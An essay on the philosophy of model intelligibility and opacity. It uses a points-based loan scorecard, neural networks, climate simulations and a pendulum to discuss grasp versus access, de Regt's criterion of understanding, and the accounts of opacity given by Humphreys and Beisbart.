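# Intelligibility of models: how grasp and access limit what an agent can understand

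## What does it mean for a model to be intelligible to someone?

A model is intelligible to someone who can understand how it behaves and how it works inside. Models here include a points system that a bank uses to grant loans, a computer simulation of the climate, and a neural network that labels photographs. Each turns inputs into outputs that people act on. Philosophers of science took up the subject when scientists came to rely on simulations with more steps than anyone could follow, and computer scientists did so when machine learning produced programs that predict well for reasons their makers often cannot state.

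A person may be unable to understand a model because it is too complex for them to take in (a limit of grasp) or because someone withholds the information they would need to study it (a limit of access).

### From a scorecard to a neural network

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard to decide on small loans. The application form has ten yes/no questions. Each "yes" earns the points shown below, and a "no" earns nothing. The lender grants the loan if the total reaches the pass mark of 60.

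| No. | Question | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the same job for two years or more? | 15 |
| 2 | Every payment on time in the past year? | 25 |
| 3 | Owns a home? | 10 |
| 4 | At the same address for three years or more? | 5 |
| 5 | Savings of at least one month's income? | 10 |
| 6 | Existing debts below a third of yearly income? | 15 |
| 7 | Bank account open for five years or more? | 5 |
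| 8 | Someone to guarantee the loan? | 5 |
| 9 | Loan below a tenth of yearly income? | 5 |
| 10 | Has repaid an earlier loan? | 5 |

Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the answer to question *i* is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and let *w*ᵢ be the points for that question. The lender grants the loan exactly when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀ ≥ 60. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different forms, and the scorecard's behaviour is the set of decisions it gives for them. Its inner workings are the points, the addition and the comparison with 60.

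A neural network does the same kind of job with many more numbers. Its simple units are arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer that delivers the prediction. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by the weights on its connections, adds up the results and passes on a value computed from the sum. The weights are numbers that play roughly the same role as the points in the scorecard. The values that the units pass on for a particular input are the network's internal activity. This activity changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

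A network's weights come from training. Developers gather examples, such as old loan applications with a record of who repaid, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit these training data. The lender's staff can explain why they chose 25 points for question 2, but nobody chose the individual weights of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, says that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people may not know which parts of the finished program come from their own instructions and which come from statistical patterns in the data.

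Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* distinguishes the training sample, the training engine (the procedure that learns from the sample) and the learned model, because each can be opaque to a person independently of the others. A company might publish the learned model but keep the sample private. Publishing the sample might not help anyone either, if it is too large to check or if developers have converted the raw data into a format that makes no sense to a human reader.

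### Predicting, knowing and understanding why

An applicant answers "yes" to questions 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the lender turns her down. A clerk who has handled hundreds of forms may have predicted this from habit, without seeing the points. A colleague may know one fact about the scorecard, such as that punctual payment carries 25 points. Neither yet understands why she was refused. To understand that, they would have to add up her points and compare the total with the pass mark. Her score is 15 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 5 = 55, which is five short, so one more "yes" to any of the remaining questions would have secured the loan.

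The difference between knowing the facts about a model and understanding it is clearer with a deep network than with a scorecard, where a single sum leads from one to the other. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature on machine learning, observe that scientists who know all the parameters of a deep network still do not understand its dynamics. Too many neurons interact, and the scientists cannot easily match the activity of those neurons to features that people recognise in the data. Beisbart and Räz also report a view on which understanding why something happens requires both knowing an explanation and having certain abilities, such as anticipating consequences without working through a full derivation. An applicant who can recite "the total was below 60" but does not know what effect a "yes" to question 4 would have had lacks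 an ability of this kind.

The question "why?" has other readings, which causes confusion. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, argues that people whose credit application fails usually want reasons that justify the decision, not just a causal explanation. The total of 55 explains the refusal, but it does not establish whether 25 points for punctual payment is fair.

The question may also concern the world that the model describes. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, discuss a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It added up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, so doctors could inspect every term. One term lowered the risk for patients with asthma. The researchers went back to the data and concluded that these patients probably received faster and more aggressive treatment. Reading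 the model was enough to see why a patient with asthma got a lower score, and intelligibility concerns only this kind of understanding. Explaining the pattern in the data took medical knowledge. Facchini and Termine have a separate name, "link opacity", for when a model conveys too little about the causes, mechanisms or laws of the thing modelled.

### The five places

A full statement of intelligibility specifies which model is intelligible to which agent, in what respect, for what purpose, and to what degree. Intelligibility depends on the agent as well as the model, but it is not a matter of opinion, just as whether a jar is within reach is a fact that depends on both the shelf and the person.

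Whether a model is intelligible to someone depends partly on the model. An applicant who can follow the scorecard in a minute may be unable to understand a large network.

Of the things intelligibility depends on, people most often leave out the agent. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among computer scientists that decision trees and linear models are transparent in themselves and neural networks are black boxes in themselves. They object that vision scientists find networks *more* transparent than rule-based models, since networks can show how something built like a brain might process visual information. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease, however, may find a decision tree and a network equally opaque. The biologist is a weak example, since she can presumably follow the tree and lacks information about genes instead. A clearer example is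 a child who cannot yet add, who finds the scorecard unintelligible even though the scorecard itself is the same. The agent may also be a team, and *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, treats transparency as always relative to an individual or a group. Paul Humphreys, the philosopher whose definition of opacity is the starting point for much of this literature, also ties opacity to an agent, though Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity does not arise from any limitation of agents.

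*Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) gives an example that shows why it matters in which respect a model is intelligible. Someone may know that a program computes *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x*² − *y*² without knowing which of infinitely many algorithms it uses. It might square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. Similarly, a lender could replace the points with a list of all 1,024 decisions, which would change the inner workings but not the behaviour.

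Zhou and Danks also make the best case for the place of purpose. They sort people by what they want from a system:

- "Affectees", such as the refused applicant, need to know what difference another input would have made.
- "Users", such as a branch manager, need to know what the system is for and when it performs acceptably.
- "Engineers" need to know the internal causal process, because they want to change it. Anyone with that aim counts as an Engineer, whatever their job.

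The same network can therefore be intelligible for one purpose but not for another. In 2020 Zhou and Danks judged that deep networks were almost never intelligible in the way Engineers require, but that test queries could make even a deep network intelligible in the way Affectees require. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) uses the term "role-relative intelligibility" for a similar idea.

If intelligibility depends on a person's purposes, a false statement about a model can make it more intelligible to them, provided that the error only affects cases they never meet. Zhou and Danks accept this odd consequence. It seems right for a manager who only has to use the scorecard, but wrong for an auditor, whose job is to look for the cases that a simplification leaves out.

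The last place is the degree to which the model is intelligible. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. They prefer this to simulatability, which is a person's ability to work out the output itself. Their example is a linear model that judges whether a text is positive or negative from the presence of thousands of words. Hardly anyone would add up thousands of terms, but anyone can look up the weight of a single word and see which way it pushes the result. Anyone who can simulate a model can also predict the effects of changes, but the reverse does not hold. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also defends a graded view of opacity for computer simulations. However, the predictive half of Weld and Bansal's measure concerns only the model's behaviour. A person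 with the list of 1,024 decisions would score perfectly on it even without having seen a single point value, so a degree of intelligibility means little unless one also specifies the respect in which the model is intelligible.

None of this makes intelligibility subjective. Zhou and Danks set aside whether a person merely *believes* a system is intelligible. Beisbart and Räz grant that different people care about different aspects of a model, but maintain that whether someone has properly addressed a given aspect is an objective matter.

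### Grasp and access

Grasp is an agent's ability to understand the information it has about a model. Access is the permission and the practical means to obtain that information. An agent can have either without the other, which gives four cases. The table shows these cases from the position of an ordinary loan applicant who wants to understand the model's inner workings.

| Case | Access | Grasp | The applicant's position |
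|---|---|---|---|
| Published scorecard | Yes | Yes | She can add up her points and see how far she fell short. |
| Secret scorecard | No | Yes | She could follow the rule easily, but the lender does not show it to her. |
| Large network with published weights | Yes | No | She can download every weight and still not see why the output was a refusal. |
| Large network behind a query service | No | No | She can submit forms and read the decisions. The weights would not help her if she had them. |

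The secret scorecard is an instance of what Müller calls "shallow" opacity, because the bank could find out the reasons but tells the customer only that the system has decided. The bank could end this opacity by disclosing the reasons. Publishing the weights of a large network does not have the same effect. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI governance, even full access to the weights may fail to reveal the causal pathways behind a particular output. This is a case of Müller's "standard" opacity, in which the experts do not know what the system does either.

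The entries in the table are approximate. Sending inputs and seeing outputs is already some access, so the "No" in the last row means only that she cannot look inside the model. The entries also depend on who the person is and what they want to know. The lender's own analysts can read the secret scorecard as if it were published. An applicant using the query service who only wants to know how a different answer to question 4 would change the result can submit a second form and find out.

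This report combines work by several authors to distinguish grasp from access. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Secrecy is a lack of access. The other two are failures of grasp, the first due more to the person's training and the second more to the model. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, identify eight sources, which they group as architectural, analytical and socio-technical. Zhou and Danks mention confidentiality and complexity as barriers for Engineers.

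Facchini and Termine come closest to the distinction between grasp and access, but their vocabulary can mislead. Their "access opacity" has three causes: designers hide details, stakeholders lack background knowledge, and systems are too complex. By "epistemic access" to an element, they mean figuring out where it sits and what it does in the system, which takes grasp as well as permission. Separating grasp from access is useful in practice, even if they turn out to overlap in places. A legislator can order a lender to publish its scorecard, but an order to publish a network's weights leaves the applicant in the third row of the table.

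### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

Authors disagree on how to use "intelligibility" and three related terms. In a review of the literature on explainable AI, Clinciu and Hastie found that writers seemed to use all four interchangeably, which confused the field. Zhou and Danks use "intelligible" as an umbrella term for whatever concerns what people can know or infer about a system.

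*Transparency* most often means disclosure. Andrada and colleagues call this "information transparency" and contrast it with "transparency-in-use", where the user stops noticing the tool, as a practised driver might with a navigation app. The app can have transparency-in-use even if its routing algorithm is hidden. Publishing a network's weights provides information transparency, at least about the weights, but the network may still be unintelligible to nearly everyone.

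*Explainability* suggests that someone can produce an explanation of the model or its outputs, though a given listener may not be able to follow it. *Interpretability* is the usual word in machine learning for features of a model, or methods applied to it, that are supposed to make it understandable to people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses *interpretability* for the research effort. Beisbart and Räz report that Adrian Erasmus and colleagues propose separating explainability from interpretability. On that proposal, networks are already explainable because they can be described as causal systems, but the explanation is too complicated to follow. Interpreting it means relating it to a second explanation that makes the first easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction stipulative. They note that computer scientists who work on interpretability are trying to understand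 the model and do not usually have a finished explanation to simplify. Beisbart and Räz therefore treat the two words as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding.

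## Why should intelligibility be a criterion of understanding?

Beisbart and Räz define interpretability in terms of understanding, which helps only if we can tell when a person understands. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, developed a criterion of understanding for scientific theories, at first with Dennis Dieks. On their account, scientists understand a phenomenon only if the theory they use to explain it is intelligible to them, which roughly means that they have the skills to work with it.

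Older accounts looked for one kind of explanation that always brings understanding. Lord Kelvin thought that physicists understand a subject when they can make a mechanical model of it, but quantum theory later covered phenomena that nobody could model that way. De Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* examines nearly three centuries of physics and finds no quality of theories that always brought understanding, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Mechanisms and pictures helped in some periods and not in others, depending on the physicists' skills.

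### Two criteria and a gas

Under De Regt's criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and does not contradict itself.

By his criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise, in qualitative terms, what typically follows from it without performing exact calculations. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that this is an "if" and not an "only if", so a theory may also be intelligible in other ways.

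De Regt and Dieks illustrate this with a gas in a closed container. Kinetic theory treats a gas as a huge number of molecules in continuous random motion. Each molecule that bounces off a wall exerts a force on it, and these collisions produce the pressure, as the textbook publisher OpenStax explains. Heating the gas while the walls stay fixed makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. If a piston compresses the gas at a constant temperature instead, the molecules move no faster but have less far to travel between walls, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure also rises.

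The exact relation is *p* = *Nmv*²/3*V*, where *N* is the number of molecules, *m* the mass of each, *v*² the average of their squared speeds and *V* the volume. Doubling every speed therefore quadruples the pressure. A physicist who sees why the pressure must go up meets the criterion without working out the factor of four. A student doesn't meet it by putting numbers into the formula and getting the right factor, with no idea what molecules have to do with pressure.

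De Regt argues that science needs intelligible theories because it aims at correct explanations, and nobody can construct a correct explanation from a theory they cannot use. The reviewer replies that someone might value explanations only as a means to accurate predictions, in which case explanations would not be an aim in their own right. The reviewer also worries about just-so stories, which people make up to fit the facts they already have. Such a story can be easy to use, consistent and in agreement with the evidence without explaining anything.

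The second worry is more serious, because de Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility rather than truth, and that scientists can therefore gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models. That may be right for gases, where physicists treat molecules as tiny hard balls. But intelligibility cannot be enough for understanding, because then a myth would provide understanding if it were useful enough.

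### From theories to models

Kinetic theory is a set of general principles from which physicists build models of particular gases. A trained neural network is already a model, and it may have been built without a theory. Applying the criterion to a network, or to the lender's scorecard, therefore requires replacing "what typically follows from the theory" with "which outputs the model typically gives".

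For the scorecard this is easy. All ten answers together are worth 100 points, and question 2, on punctual payment, is worth 25 of them. An applicant who has missed a payment can lose only 15 more points and still reach 60. A loan officer can see from this, without counting the possible forms, that such people will rarely get a loan. A count confirms it. Of the 512 possible forms with a "no" to question 2, only 40 lead to a loan, compared with 325 of the 512 with a "yes".

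The ban on exact calculation has to change for models, though. Anyone with a network and a computer can get the exact output by running the network. If that counted, people would understand every model they could run. But an applicant who adds up her own points is also doing an exact calculation, which is just what she needs to do. The ban should therefore allow arithmetic but rule out letting the model, or a copy of it, produce the answer.

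Truth also matters more when the thing to understand is the model itself, because the explanation has to match what the model computes, a property that researchers call faithfulness. If someone claims that a network refuses loan applicants because they changed jobs recently, but the network ignores employment, the claim is false, however useful the person finds it. Physicists may have good reasons to idealise molecules, but those reasons don't justify an auditor in telling a convenient falsehood about why a network refuses loans.

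### What is it to grasp an explanation?

Philosophers use "grasp" for whatever connects a person to an explanation so that they understand. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) starts from what he calls the simple view, that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, which leaves open what grasp is.

Alison Hills treats it as a set of abilities. Let *p* be the fact that the lender refused the applicant, and *q* the reason, which is that her answers earned 55 points and the pass mark is 60. Let *p*′ and *q*′ be a similar fact and its reason, such as the refusal of her neighbour and the neighbour's points. Someone who understands why *p* can, in the right circumstances:

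1. follow an explanation of why *p* that somebody else gives;
2. explain why *p* in their own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is likely;
4. conclude from *q*′ that *p*′, or that *p*′ is likely;
5. give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
6. give *q*′ as the explanation when told that *p*′.

Abilities 4 and 6 matter most. A person could manage much of the rest by memorising one case, but that wouldn't be enough for the neighbour's form, which is new to them.

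Strevens groups Hills with de Regt and Catherine Elgin as philosophers who tie understanding to abilities. On his own, narrower account, an explanation consists mainly of properties and the relations between them, and a person grasps a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it, even if they cannot define it. Entomologists grasped explanations about insects well without a correct philosophical theory of what an insect is, and dog owners follow explanations of canine behaviour because they can recognise dogs.

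The two accounts give similar verdicts on a scorecard, where every question is in plain English, but they could differ on a network. Suppose an engineer explains a refusal by saying that a certain hidden unit was highly active, and that high activity in this unit lowers the score. A listener can repeat this and draw the right conclusion about the neighbour, provided someone tells them how active the unit was. If they cannot recognise which applicants make the unit active, then on Strevens's account they still do not grasp part of the explanation. This seems right, because much of the difficulty with networks is that the explanation depends on properties that people have no word for.

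Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, thinks that ability is too weak a requirement for understanding. Sight is an ability, and a person with sharper eyes sees more detail, but they do not thereby understand more, just as standing in an archive is not the same as understanding history. Stuart instead requires skills, which are abilities that a person can learn, use on purpose and control. Someone who has downloaded all the weights of a network but lacks the skill to read them is like the person standing in the archive.

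### A test in three parts

These accounts yield a test for models. An agent understands a model to the extent that the agent can:

- predict its outputs for new inputs;
- say why those outputs arise;
- say which change would alter them.

Prediction is the model version of de Regt and Dieks's criterion, and of Hills's abilities 3 and 4. Saying why corresponds to abilities 2, 5 and 6. To answer the question about changes, the person has to compare cases and say what the output would have been with *q*′ in place of *q*. Weld and Bansal's measure of intelligibility is a version of this third part.

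Here is how several people who know something about the scorecard would do.

| Person | Predicts new outputs | Says why | Says which change would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who goes by habit | Usually | No | Sometimes |
| Colleague who has memorised "she scored 55 and needed 60" | No | Only in her case | No |
| Applicant with a list of all 1,024 decisions | Yes | No | For changed answers only |
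| Applicant with the published scorecard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The applicant with the list shows why prediction is not enough. If the lender cut the points for punctual payment from 25 to 20, her list would be out of date and she could not correct it, whereas the applicant with the scorecard could make the correction.

The questions must use new inputs, or the person could answer from memory. They must answer without running the model, and the reason they give must be faithful to the model. The tester should include unusual cases as well as ordinary ones, since people who have learned a procedure by rote do well on ordinary cases.

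Someone can pass one of the test's three parts and fail another. A programmer may understand every line of a small weather simulation and be able to explain in general terms why its outputs arise, yet be unable to predict them in her head because tiny differences in the starting values grow too quickly. She still understands something about the simulation, so the test should report three results rather than a single pass or fail. Her results may also depend on how much time she has and whether she can use pencil and paper.

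### Is the test asking for the wrong thing?

One objection to this criterion is that intelligibility may be only a feeling. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of having understood something is a poor guide to whether an explanation is any good. That sense owes a lot to overconfidence and to hindsight, which makes an outcome look obvious to people who already know it. A criterion based on it would favor explanations that are told smoothly, whether or not they are good.

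In *Making sense of understanding*, de Regt (2004) read Trout as dismissing understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous to knowledge, and defended a pragmatic conception on which understanding does matter. He treats understanding as a skill in using theories, which a person can have without any particular feeling. Trout, who gives a realist account of genuine understanding, replied that de Regt had misread him and overlooked his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding.

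Both sides reject the feeling as a criterion but disagree about what should replace it. The three-part test does not have to settle this disagreement because it requires both skill and accuracy. The person must get new cases right, and the reason they give must be the model's real one. Wrong answers get no credit, however confident the person is. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can tell when their answers would get no credit.

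Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding comes from knowing a good explanation, and doubts that talk of skills adds anything. In 2012 he wrote that even if de Regt is right, this means that understanding a deductive explanation takes skill in deductive reasoning, and asked, "do we really need a theory of understanding to tell us that?" He later stressed that he had offered his simpler alternative only as a foil. His point was that de Regt had given no reason to think anything would be lost by adopting it.

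Strevens gives such a reason through the examples of two students. One studies biology and must calculate how fast a gene variant will disappear from a group of animals. The simple models assume that the animals mate at random. When they don't, biologists often keep the model but enter an "effective population" smaller than the actual one. For example, a standard formula for herds with unequal numbers of breeding males and females turns 10 males and 90 females into 4 × 10 × 90 / (10 + 90) = 36 animals. The student has learned the formulas by rote and applies them correctly. He has a justified, true belief in the right explanation, but he cannot say why he should enter 36 for a herd of 100.

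The other student is learning Newton's laws and wants to explain why a block slides down a smooth slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down with a force *mg*. If the slope is at an angle θ, the block presses into it with a force *mg* cos θ, and the slope pushes back with an equal force. Adding this push to gravity leaves a net force of *mg* sin θ down the slope. The student draws the push where her teacher told her to and gets every exam question about slopes right, but she does not see why a stationary slope should push on anything. In less familiar problems, students at this stage leave such forces out or put them in the wrong place.

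These are good cases against the claim that knowledge in the ordinary sense is enough for understanding. They are less decisive against Khalifa because, as Strevens notes, his notion of scientific knowledge is richer than the ordinary one. Khalifa could say that the students lack some further knowledge, about why populations need correcting or when surfaces push. Strevens grants that many abilities depend on what people know and that the line between the two approaches is not sharp, so the dispute is partly about words. For models, either side needs the three-part test or something like it, because it would expose the gap whatever we call it. Neither side should count a file of weights as a good explanation that its owner only has to "know" to understand it.

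### Can an opaque model help people understand the world?

De Regt's account makes intelligibility a condition for understanding phenomena. If this condition applied to all models, scientists could use deep networks to learn what will happen but never why. Emily Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can learn why from such models, and that the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

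She begins with a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to stand for people of two races. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. This shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. The model could not show why real cities are segregated until researchers tested, many years later, whether such preferences influence where people move, and found some limited evidence that they do.

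Someone can use Schelling's model to understand segregation without knowing how the model runs. Programmers have written it in many languages, and the user need not know which one, or what path a particular coin took. Sullivan accepts that people could hardly explain anything with the model if they knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. But she thinks that deep networks are not this opaque. Their makers know how they trained and tested them. The makers can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output, to catch a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

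Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she takes to be equally opaque.

- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on over 700,000 patients and tested its predictions on 76,214 of them for 78 medical problems. It raised predictive accuracy by 15%, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test says little. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests and not the causes of disease.
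- A classifier of skin images identifies melanoma, and its developers claim that it does so better than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that the look of a mole indicates whether it is cancerous, so the link is strong, at least for the white skin on which the developers mainly trained it.
- A face classifier guesses whether people are gay or straight from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it reached an accuracy of 91% for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. But the model also picks up on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

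On her reading, the melanoma network lets people understand something about skin cancer, Deep Patient mostly suggests hypotheses to test, and the face classifier gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. Since all three are equally opaque, she concludes that the strength of the link explains the difference.

The comparison supports part of this conclusion by showing that the link matters. It cannot show that opacity does not matter, because the models compared do not differ in opacity. Showing that would require two models with equally good links, one opaque and one not, that gave the same understanding. One may also wonder how much of the understanding in the melanoma case comes from the network and how much from existing dermatology. De Regt could say that dermatology is the intelligible theory his criterion requires, and that the network is an instrument for applying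 it.

Räz and Beisbart reply that whether Sullivan is right depends on what she means by understanding. In a weak sense, which might cover seeing that a disease can be predicted from records, people can understand things with a network they do not understand, but then her claim is modest. In the strong sense of being able to explain why the phenomenon occurs, they argue that the claim fails, because someone who cannot say what the network does with the data cannot use what it does to explain the disease.

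Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity, which helps to locate the disagreement. People may not know how a network gets from input to output, or what it has learned about its subject. With a traditional climate simulation, they often lack only the first kind of knowledge. Scientists wrote its equations with terms for wind and temperature, so they know what the program represents even if they cannot follow its billions of steps. With a trained network, they may lack both kinds. Boge expects a gap between discovery and explanation, in which a network finds a pattern that scientists have no concepts to describe.

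Sullivan's argument is strong when it concerns how a model is implemented, including details such as the programming language of Schelling's model and most individual weights. It is much weaker when it concerns what the model computes, because researchers have to know which pattern in the model to test before they can check whether the link between the model and the world holds. The saliency maps she discusses are one way to find that pattern.

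Sullivan moves closer to her critics in later work. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) returns to the pneumonia patients from Weld and Bansal's discussion. The most accurate model was an opaque neural network. It relied on the assumption that patients with a very low risk of dying when treated in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Researchers could see from a more readable model trained on the same data that this assumption fails for patients with asthma. They inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and did not put the network into practice. This is close to the comparison missing above, with the same data and less opacity, and here the more intelligible model revealed the weak link.

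The case also involves inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. If wrongly accepting that a model represents the risks of pneumonia could kill patients, researchers should ask for more evidence than they would if a mistake were harmless. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that higher stakes raise the standard for checking a model against the world and also call for more transparency about the inferences the model makes. Higher stakes therefore raise the requirements for the model's intelligibility as well as for its link to the world.

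What counts as enough also depends on the setting. Sullivan compares COMPAS, a secret program that American courts have used to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, with an imaginary and equally opaque program that estimates cancer risk. Suppose both programs use a person's postcode. A doctor can justify extra screening by saying that people in the patient's area get this cancer more often, but a judge can't justify refusing parole by citing crime in the prisoner's area, because the prisoner can object that what matters is what he himself would do.

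Understanding a model and understanding the world through it are different things, and neither guarantees the other. An applicant can understand the scorecard completely without learning why punctual payers repay their loans, or whether they do. A dermatologist can learn something about moles from a network whose weights mean nothing to her, if she knows roughly what the network responds to and there is good evidence connecting it to the moles themselves. Intelligibility is therefore not required for every use of a model, and people may have reason to rely on one they do not understand at all. But intelligibility is what understanding the model consists in, and anyone who wants to explain the world with the model's help also needs to understand some of what it has learned.

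## Is opacity a fact about the model or about the person studying it?

Most philosophers who write about opacity start from two definitions that make it relative to an agent, whereas everyday talk treats it as a property of the neural network alone. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every element of it that is "epistemically relevant" (relevant to knowledge). The process is *essentially* opaque to the agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements.

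Let *E* be the set of relevant elements of a process. The definitions then come to this:

- The process is opaque to agent *X* at time *t* if *E* has some member that *X* does not know at *t*.
- The process is essentially opaque to *X* if, given *X*'s nature, there could be no time at which *X* knows every member of *E*.

Suppose the lender keeps its scorecard secret on Monday and publishes it on Tuesday. The scoring of the applicant's form is opaque to her on Monday but not after she reads the scorecard, although the scorecard hasn't changed. The scoring was never essentially opaque to her, because she was always capable of following it. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce them in practice.

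Strictly, the definitions of opacity apply to processes. San Pedro infers that the process of carrying out an equation or algorithm can be opaque, but the equation or algorithm itself is not. For a trained model, that process is the computation from one input to one output.

### Which steps matter?

Whether a model is opaque depends a lot on which elements are relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this unclear, along with what it means to know an element. Knowing a step might mean knowing that it occurs, what it is for, what goes in and comes out, or whether its result is correct. There are also several ways to divide a computation into steps. We can describe a climate simulation as a single calculation that approximately solves some equations, as a series of calculations for successive moments, or as a vast number of additions and multiplications.

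The definition does not support Humphreys's conclusion that simulations are opaque, whether the steps are large or small. If they are large, there are few of them and their results appear in the output, so a scientist can know them and the simulation is not opaque. Nobody can know all the steps if they are small, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Scientists use instruments without knowing much about how they work, and Humphreys himself accepts that leaving out details can improve understanding.

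The dilemma is less damaging for neural networks. Take a network with ten inputs, 100 hidden units and one output. If each multiplication counts as a step, a run has 10 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 1,100 steps, and it would be odd to insist that an engineer know every one. If computing the hidden layer counts as one step and computing the output as another, a run has only two. The engineer can print the results of both, but the first is a list of 100 numbers that may mean nothing to her, unlike the temperatures and winds in a climate simulation.

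Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, instead define opacity as an agent's inability to survey all the steps of a justification. Beisbart grants that this avoids the dilemma but thinks it leaves something out. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked all the relevant computations in a simulation. She may know that a variable *v* exceeded 0.8 at one step and 1 at the next without seeing that the earlier value helps explain the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if a computation had gone wrong.

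The claim about *v* is hard to accept as it stands, since Susan could hardly check a step without applying the rule that produces it from the earlier values. The point about what would have happened is convincing, because even a complete record of one run does not include the runs that might have happened instead, and Susan would need a further calculation to find those.

Beisbart's own proposal starts from the ordinary meaning of "opaque", which is hard to see through or understand. On his account, a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He doesn't define opacity as a mere lack of knowledge, because then a simple scorecard that nobody had bothered to read would be opaque. He also doesn't require that knowledge be impossible, since nobody could then ever overcome opacity.

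Beisbart applies the proposal to HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office. In one run, the average sea level rises by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To know why the run gave this result, a scientist needs to know the starting conditions, the model's equations, and that the program solves those equations well enough. Beisbart thinks this is manageable. To understand why, she would also have to say how the result would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would have given a rise of 0.32 metres instead, and that is extremely difficult.

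She could change the treatment of clouds and run the program again, but Beisbart replies that needing a method this slow still counts as a difficulty. He cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of the model needed about four hours of processor time for each simulated month. At that rate, simulating the 110 years to 2100 would take about 220 days. Scientists who do many such runs may learn to judge the direction of an effect, but often not its size.

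Beisbart's definition counts the difficulty faced by average scientists who have built the simulation and just run it for the first time. Because they built it, they know its variables, its equations and how the program implements them. The definition therefore still depends on a particular kind of agent.

Scientists in this position already have access to the model, so the definition measures only grasp. By this standard the secret scorecard is not opaque, because anyone who had built it would understand it at once, yet the applicant can't see why the lender refused her. Beisbart says that whatever is difficult for these scientists is also difficult for laypeople. That is plausible, but laypeople also have difficulty with things these scientists find easy, so his measure gives at most a minimum for how opaque a model is to the public.

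### More and less opaque

Under Humphreys's definitions, a process is either opaque to an agent or not, and a single unknown element is enough to make it opaque. A program therefore counts as opaque both to an engineer who has forgotten one line of it and to someone who has never seen it. San Pedro argues that the definitions still allow for degrees of opacity, because an agent can learn more about a process over time, two agents can know different amounts about it at the same moment, and one agent may find some processes harder than others. Essential opacity also comes in degrees, but the agent's nature sets a minimum.

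His example is a simple pendulum of length *L*. Its angle θ obeys the equation d²θ/d*t*² + (*g*/*L*) sin θ = 0, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Standard methods do not solve this equation, so scientists have a computer approximate the motion numerically. But for small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ, so an expert can replace sin θ with θ. The equation then has the solution θ(*t*) = θ₀ cos(√(*g*/*L*) *t*) for a pendulum released from the angle θ₀. Someone who knows a little calculus can follow every step and see without a computer that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce the opacity of a simulation and sometimes remove it.

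One objection is that the result is no longer a computer simulation. He replies that it still is if "simulation" covers the whole practice of choosing and simplifying a model. He also admits that the expert's knowledge may be opaque too, in which case the opacity has only moved to the expert.

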